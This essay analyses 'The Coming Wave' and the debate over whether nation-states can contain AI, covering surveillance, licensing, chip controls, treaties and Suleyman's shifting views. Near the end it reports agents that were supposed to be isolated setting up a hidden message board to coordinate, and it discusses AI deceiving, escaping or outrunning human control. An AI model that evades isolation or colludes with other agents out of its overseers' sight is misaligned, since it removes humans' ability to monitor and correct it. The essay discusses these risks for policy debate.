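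Officers still had to enter much of the data and make the visits. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in 1989, for a population of some 16 million. AI that could read every message and track every face would do most of that work at far lower cost. It would also remove a weakness of past dictatorships, whose police and informers could refuse orders or change sides. A state with such AI could keep order and run excellent hospitals, so it might meet the terms of the bargain as defined in the glossary while its citizens lost every means of enforcing them.

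### The dilemma

Suleyman and Bhaskar's twelfth chapter explains how fear of small groups could produce a surveillance state. They mention Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 13 people, and worry about what a similar group could do with better tools. Since almost anyone could join such a group, watching a few known enemies would not be enough. After an engineered pandemic, or perhaps just a near miss, many people would want the government to watch everyone.

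A government that refused would risk another catastrophe, while one that agreed would build what the historian Lewis Mumford called a "megamachine", a social system fused with technology and run for the benefit of impersonal organisations. Banning the technologies would risk the stagnation that Suleyman and Bhaskar think makes societies collapse. They call the space between catastrophe and dystopia the "narrow path" and think it shrinks as the technologies get cheaper.

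Bostrom had already followed this reasoning in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones. Software would check the recordings for signs that the wearer was making a weapon.

Fear has led to more surveillance before. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of September 2001, and the National Security Agency later relied on it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. A democracy can therefore reverse such measures, although in this case it did so only after several years and a leak.

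The assumption that surveillance would prevent catastrophe is weaker. The Soviet Union watched its citizens closely and still accidentally released anthrax at Sverdlovsk, then lied about the cause for more than a decade. Officials without critics can hide their mistakes more easily, and are then less likely to fix them. A surveillance state could therefore leave people with both repression and catastrophe.

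### Whether proliferation is the main threat

Suleyman told Wiblin that proliferation was the primary threat to the nation-state and also that the misuse of centralised power was equally bad. These claims are consistent if they concern harm to different parties. Proliferation could leave the state unable to protect anyone, while authoritarianism threatens the people who live under a state, even a strong one.

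The two claims are harder to combine when someone has to choose a policy. Restricting powerful models makes it harder for small groups to misuse them, but it leaves them in the hands of a few companies and governments. Suppose a restriction cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 6% and raises the chance of tyranny from 5% to 8%. If both outcomes are equally bad, the restriction is barely worth having. If it raises the chance of tyranny to 10% instead, it does more harm than good. Nobody can estimate these chances well, and we can't work out which case we are in from the claim that proliferation is the primary threat.

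The ranking was also convenient for Suleyman. Wiblin had asked whether his company, Inflection, was speeding up a dangerous race by planning to train a model 10 or 100 times larger than GPT-4. Suleyman replied that the main threat was the spread of power, not the models' existence, which made open release look more dangerous than his own training runs. Earlier in the interview, he conceded that his position on open source was "a bit of a total conflict of interest", though he still believed it was right.

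### Escape from the state

Suleyman told Wiblin that we do not want to live in a "hyper-libertarian" world after the nation-state. In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), the investment writer James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of *The Times*, largely welcomed the prospect. They argued that the size of governments depends on how profitable violence is. Industrial states could tax factories and mines, which cannot move, and spent the money on mass armies. Encrypted wealth is much harder to seize because it can cross borders in seconds. Governments would have to compete for rich residents as businesses compete for customers, and the nation-state would break up. Davidson and Rees-Mogg also predicted digital money outside state control, eleven years before the paper that proposed Bitcoin.

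They predict that states will fail mainly because the rich stop paying for them, even if nobody commits an act of terror. So far this has not happened. Average statutory corporate tax rates in the OECD fell from about 32% in 2000 to about 24%, so governments do compete for capital that can move abroad. But total tax revenue rose from about 33% of GDP to 34% over roughly the same period. Most people have homes and jobs they cannot move abroad, and even a very mobile investor needs a court to enforce contracts.

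The escape that Davidson and Rees-Mogg imagined depends on encryption that governments cannot break. But the recommended replacement for the cryptography in which Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses is a set of standards from a US government agency. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that the two companies are hurrying to adopt new security.

### A state that no longer needs its people

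*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the bargain could fail while the state stays rich and strong. In its account, citizens influence governments directly, by voting, and indirectly, because states have relied on them to work, pay taxes and fight. Even dictators have needed enough people to cooperate. Drawing on Tilly, the paper argues that this dependence encouraged rulers to educate the population and extend political rights.

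If AI does most of the work, a government could fund itself with taxes from AI companies and replace many of its officials and soldiers with AI. It would then have much less reason to listen to its citizens. People might be comfortable for a while and lose only their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until many cannot afford basic necessities.

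Suleyman and Bhaskar expect job losses to leave the state short of money. On Kulveit and colleagues' argument, the bargain could fail even if the state had plenty of money and there were no terrorists or accidents. Their argument also implies that containment would not be enough, because AI could replace the workers on whom the state depends even if only licensed companies had powerful AI and nobody ever misused it.

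The closest existing comparison is with countries that depend on oil revenue. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing the use of AI, uses this comparison to argue that governments should pass such a tax now, while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. It overstates the case by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries with extensive public services. But Saudi citizens do not elect a national legislature, which fits Kulveit and colleagues' warning better than poverty would.

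Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. In a 2011 study that tracked countries over many decades, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make countries more authoritarian. But Michael Ross found in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil had made dictatorships more durable since about 1980. The evidence from oil states therefore gives only modest support to the idea that states neglect people they do not need.

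Pensioners are another difficulty for that idea. Most neither work nor fight, yet rich democracies spend very large sums on them, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that votes matter only while officials, police and soldiers respect the result, and that people have always done those jobs. That is plausible, but no state has yet replaced those people with machines.

### A bargain already broken

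Rana Dasgupta thinks states have already broken the bargain. In *What's Next For Nation-States?*, an extract from *After Nations* (2026), he traces the decline to the late 1970s, when finance began to escape national control. Rich states lost much of their power over money, and giant corporations overtook them in many areas of technology. He does not expect states to collapse, because despotic ones have often done well, but he says they may "cease to be dependable as platforms for thriving human societies". In *The breaking of nation-states*, Kinstler (2026) sums up Dasgupta's account as one of betrayal of the grand bargain.

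On Dasgupta's account, stopping AI tomorrow would not repair the bargain. Dasgupta also hopes that technology will help people build political institutions alongside the state. His ideas include digital citizenship that ignores country of origin, taxes collected by blockchain, and AI that monitors the opinions of a whole community. Suleyman mostly sees such dispersal of power as a danger.

The claim of betrayal is too sweeping for rich countries. Public social spending in the OECD has risen since 1980 to about a fifth of GDP. Ageing populations explain part of the increase, and higher spending does not prove that services are better. Still, the increase is hard to reconcile with the claim that these states have given up on their citizens.

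Dasgupta's remedies have their own problems. Kinstler points out that digital identity systems have made statelessness harder to escape in India, Kenya and the Dominican Republic, and that a government could turn opinion-monitoring AI against its population. The reviewer for Engelsberg Ideas was much more favourable, but was still unsure whether to trust companies such as Meta and TikTok with a new political order.

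Open Magazine's *Death of the Nation-State* objects that Dasgupta expects technology companies to overthrow the state, when capturing it from within is easier and safer. Some East India Company men did much the same in the eighteenth century, when they used fortunes made in India to buy seats in Parliament.

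## Whether nation-states can contain the technology

Suleyman and Bhaskar's remedy is to strengthen the state and restrain the technology at the same time. Their fourteenth chapter sets out ten steps toward containment:

1. Fund technical safety research on the scale of the Apollo programme.
2. Audit powerful systems so that outsiders know what they can do.
3. Use choke points in the supply chain to buy time.
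4. Get critics of the technology to help build it.
5. Give companies motives other than profit.
6. Help governments build technology themselves and regulate it.
7. Form alliances and sign treaties.
8. Encourage developers to admit failures and share what they learn.
9. Build a public movement that demands these controls.
10. Make the other steps reinforce one another, since none is enough alone.

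Choke points, capable governments and treaties depend most on the state.

### Buying time

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of advanced chips, and their production has choke points, stages that only a few suppliers can carry out. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and ASML supplies the machines TSMC uses. A government that controls exports from one of these companies can slow down everyone who depends on it. It cannot control a trained model in this way, because people can copy the model for almost nothing.

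Choke points also give governments a way to contain AI without mass surveillance. If dangerous AI can come only from a few dozen data centres, a government can inspect those and leave everyone else alone, whereas if anyone can build it in a garage, the government has to watch everyone. The narrow path is therefore easiest to follow while production is concentrated.

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Suleyman told Wiblin that this was "a declaration of economic war". But he guessed that it slowed Chinese companies by only 30% to 50%, because they could link more of the weaker chips they were still allowed to buy. He expected the loss of the next generation of chips to hurt them much more. Three years later, China still makes the best open-weight model. It lags by about three months, which is too short to pass most laws, and nobody knows how much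 the controls have affected that lag.

Choke points also weaken as AI becomes more efficient. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. By 2023, Suleyman said, developers were getting similar abilities from models with 1.5 to 2 billion, roughly a hundredth as many. Training costs had fallen much less, but the smaller models were far cheaper to run. Chip controls can therefore limit who trains new models but do little to stop people from running existing ones.

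### Expertise and licences

Suleyman and Bhaskar want governments to use the time to hire engineers, pay them competitively and build some systems themselves. A government that can't evaluate a model has to take the developer's word for what it does. Suleyman and Bhaskar would also require developers of the most powerful systems to hold a licence and meet binding safety standards, much as a company needs official approval to launch a rocket. To pay for public services as jobs disappear, they would shift taxes from labour to capital. Together these measures are meant to restore the protection and public services that citizens expect from the bargain.

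In 2023 Suleyman called for laws that would require companies to disclose the size of their latest models, create a framework for dangerous abilities such as coaching people to make biological weapons, and keep chatbots out of elections. He was less sure who should do the checking. Academics who learned a company's secrets might soon take a job with a competitor, so he preferred the security consultants who already test companies' computer systems, because their business depends on discretion.

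In 2026 the US government acted faster than the book would lead us to expect. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and that the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

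A state can evidently stop a frontier model, at least when the company keeps it on its own servers. But the American system lacks the public standards Suleyman and Bhaskar have in mind, so the state has grown stronger without new constraints, or what Acemoglu and Robinson call shackles on the Leviathan. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reports that officials were still withholding details of the framework in early November. Without those details, developers can't be sure how to comply, and voters can't tell whether officials are blocking dangerous models or punishing companies they dislike.

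In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls it the first state law to require such audits. If open models stay three months behind the best public models, people will have been able to download models as capable as the best of July 2026 for more than a year by the time the audits start. The audits could still catch careless developers, but they will come too late to stop those abilities from spreading.

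The European Union has fallen behind its own timetable for regulating AI. Its AI Act originally imposed duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of people. As the book's point about omni-use would suggest, this ban on one kind of product began to apply well before the general rules, about four months after the amendment took effect.

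The claim that states cannot keep up is only partly right. They have been slow to write general rules, but they have moved quickly when using existing powers against a few known companies, a method with fewer safeguards.

### Treaties and sovereignty

A country that restrains its companies may fear that its rivals will overtake it. Treaties are supposed to remove that fear by restraining everyone. Suleyman and Bhaskar's examples include the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers, which governments agreed to before any army depended on such weapons.

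The UN convention that produced the laser ban has also hosted the talks on autonomous weapons, which have gone much more slowly. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that on 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The Pentagon aims to have its Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027, about a year before the experts are due to finish, according to a memo described in DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026).

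Even a binding treaty may fail if nobody can check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which ratified it in 1975, was still producing anthrax at Sverdlovsk in 1979. AI training might be easier to verify than biology because the largest data centres are hard to hide, but inspectors could not count the copies of a model that had already leaked.

Khooshabeh and Underwood think Suleyman's own reasoning implies that containment takes more than individual nation-states. If almost anyone can eventually use Chinese or American advances, they argue, power will spread in a way that "no one nation-state should rationally expect to contain alone". In their view, competition between states follows from a political order that people are free to change. They think containment requires cooperation, which means states must give up some sovereignty. The options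 they mention range from world government to much smaller sacrifices.

The book has a partial answer, because its ten steps include alliances and it never claims that one state can succeed alone. States also remain sovereign when they sign treaties. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that the right to enter into international agreements is an attribute of sovereignty. Countries that already admit international inspectors to their civil nuclear plants are still nation-states.

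But a treaty on AI might have to bind a powerful state that wanted to leave, and ordinary treaties are bad at this. The negotiations in Geneva support Khooshabeh and Underwood's account of this problem. They also make the proposed solution look unlikely, since governments that won't commit to binding rules on one kind of weapon probably won't hand over wider powers.

### Whether the plan is realistic

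Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain who reviewed *The Coming Wave* for Air University, considers most, if not all, of the ten steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of the bureaucracy and cost. He finds the tone alarmist and thinks the book neglects the possibility that societies will adapt gradually. He also complains that Suleyman undermines his own case by showing how often containment has failed, as when the Ottoman Empire tried to restrict printing. Khansa Qureshi, reviewing the book in 2023 for the Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies in Islamabad, calls the plan thorough but says its effectiveness "hinges on implementation". Her review repeats a description of the plan as a "utopian dream".

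Suleyman and Bhaskar concede that containment looks close to impossible, but argue that people must attempt it anyway because the alternatives are catastrophe and dystopia. That is not a sufficient reason, because a failed attempt could also do harm. A government could acquire sweeping powers over AI developers and still fail to stop the models from spreading, leaving its citizens with an uncontained technology and a state that is harder to restrain.

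Worley's prediction has also held up only in part. One American state now requires audits, and the federal government has forced a company to withdraw its best models, so at least two of the steps were more attainable than they looked. The complaint about adaptation is stronger. Britain's cybersecurity agency found that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, and organizations can take measures such as installing updates without a treaty.

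### The conflict of interest

Suleyman admitted a conflict of interest in arguing for limits on open models while building closed ones, but the problem extends beyond open models. As Wiblin pointed out, the book calls for "buying time, slowing down", yet Inflection was building one of the world's largest supercomputers.

Besides arguing that proliferation was the main threat, Suleyman defended his own part in building AI. He said commercial and geopolitical incentives were so strong that others would build the models with or without him. He also argued that taking part gave him influence. Inflection was one of seven companies that had signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House that July, and he believed that people had to build AI to show that it could be made safe.

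These defences are in tension. If one company is too small to affect the pace of AI, it needs some other way to affect AI safety, such as inventing a technique that competitors copy. Inflection's later history supports the first defence better than the second. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff, and Inflection stopped competing at the frontier. AI progress did not noticeably slow afterwards, and there is no obvious sign that AI became less safe.

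In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that governments should take a warning from Anthropic seriously but not use it "as cover for entrenching US labs" or for escalating rivalry with Beijing. O'Sullivan (2025) makes a related complaint in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticising technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

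Licensing could entrench large companies even if everyone involved were sincere. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 50% for one that earns $10 million. Large companies can also afford to send experts to the meetings where officials write the standards. A government could exempt small developers, but then one of them could release a dangerous model.

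This is a reason to look at whom each of Suleyman's proposals would burden, though it doesn't show that the proposals are wrong. Limits on open models mainly hurt his competitors, whereas disclosure rules and audits would also constrain his own company. He supported both in 2023. He also told Wiblin how many advanced chips Inflection was using (6,000, rising to 22,000 by December) because he thought every leading company should be open about the scale of its training.

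### How Suleyman's views have changed

In the same interview, Suleyman said that the obsession with superintelligence had been a "seismic distraction" from the policy debate. He rejected the idea that a model might deceive people and escape, which he considered a misleading comparison with humans, and said that Inflection was not trying to build a superintelligence. His objection was partly tactical, since he also told Wiblin that ten times more people should work on misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend.

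Two years after *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman announced in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) that he would lead a new superintelligence team at Microsoft. Axios reported in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) that a contract with OpenAI had until then prevented Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence. Suleyman says that "humanist" superintelligence will have limited autonomy, concentrate on particular fields such as medicine and remain under human control. He also admits that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how such systems can be kept safe, and that less careful developers might move faster.

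Suleyman told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating no matter what would be a "crazy suicide mission". In Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), he promised that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that could "run away from us". Licences are supposed to replace this kind of promise, which leaves Microsoft to decide for itself whether a system is that dangerous after spending enormous sums on it. Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience* reports his estimate that competing at the frontier will cost "hundreds of billions of dollars" over the next decade.

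By September 2026 Suleyman's concern about losing control had become much more concrete. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) objects to Anthropic training its model Claude to treat its own consciousness as an open question. He thinks that AI systems are not conscious, and that a system trained to expect rights might be impossible to control. As evidence of the danger he cites the Hugging Face break-in, in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another built a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. He writes that they could "coordinate, deceive, escape, and self-sacrifice", although in 2023 he was wary of even using the word "deception" about AI. He also has a conflict of interest, because Microsoft competes with Anthropic, though it has also invested in it.

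He repeated the warning in a BBC interview that week. *Mustafa Suleyman warns AI could become 1 silicon species* (Hunt, 2026) reports that he said companies giving AI systems their own objectives, money and assets were "seeding a new silicon species" that would compete with people for resources. He called for independent scrutiny and better tools for monitoring AI, but Hunt notes that he did not say whether the checks should be mandatory. This is vaguer than the three rules he wanted made law in 2023. He still supports regulation, however, and warned in The Independent's *Microsoft’s Mustafa Suleyman warns against ‘uncontrollable’ AI* that without it AI could escape control within a few years.

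The state is also less central to his account than it was. In 2023 he said that nation-states should address most of the threats in the book. In the 2025 essay he writes that every laboratory, start-up and government must work on containment, permanently. His emphasis has also moved from the danger of powerful tools in too many hands to the danger of tools that nobody controls. Restricting who has AI helps with the first danger but not necessarily with the second, since a licensed company could lose control of its own system. To address the second, governments would need enough expertise to judge what the licensed companies are building, which makes the sixth of the ten steps more important than the book suggests.

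Suleyman discussed AI with the historian Yuval Noah Harari in The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), published by Microsoft in November. In *Alignment, Containment, and Fear*, Diamandis (2026), a friend of Suleyman's, says the two debated whether humans can control a superintelligence and whether institutions can move as fast as the technology. Harari argued that in the long run a superintelligence is unlikely to stay under the control of much less intelligent humans. If he is right, inspecting such a system once it is built would not be enough, and licences and treaties would have to prevent anyone from building it. Suleyman has promised that Microsoft would stop in time, but he can't make that promise for its competitors.
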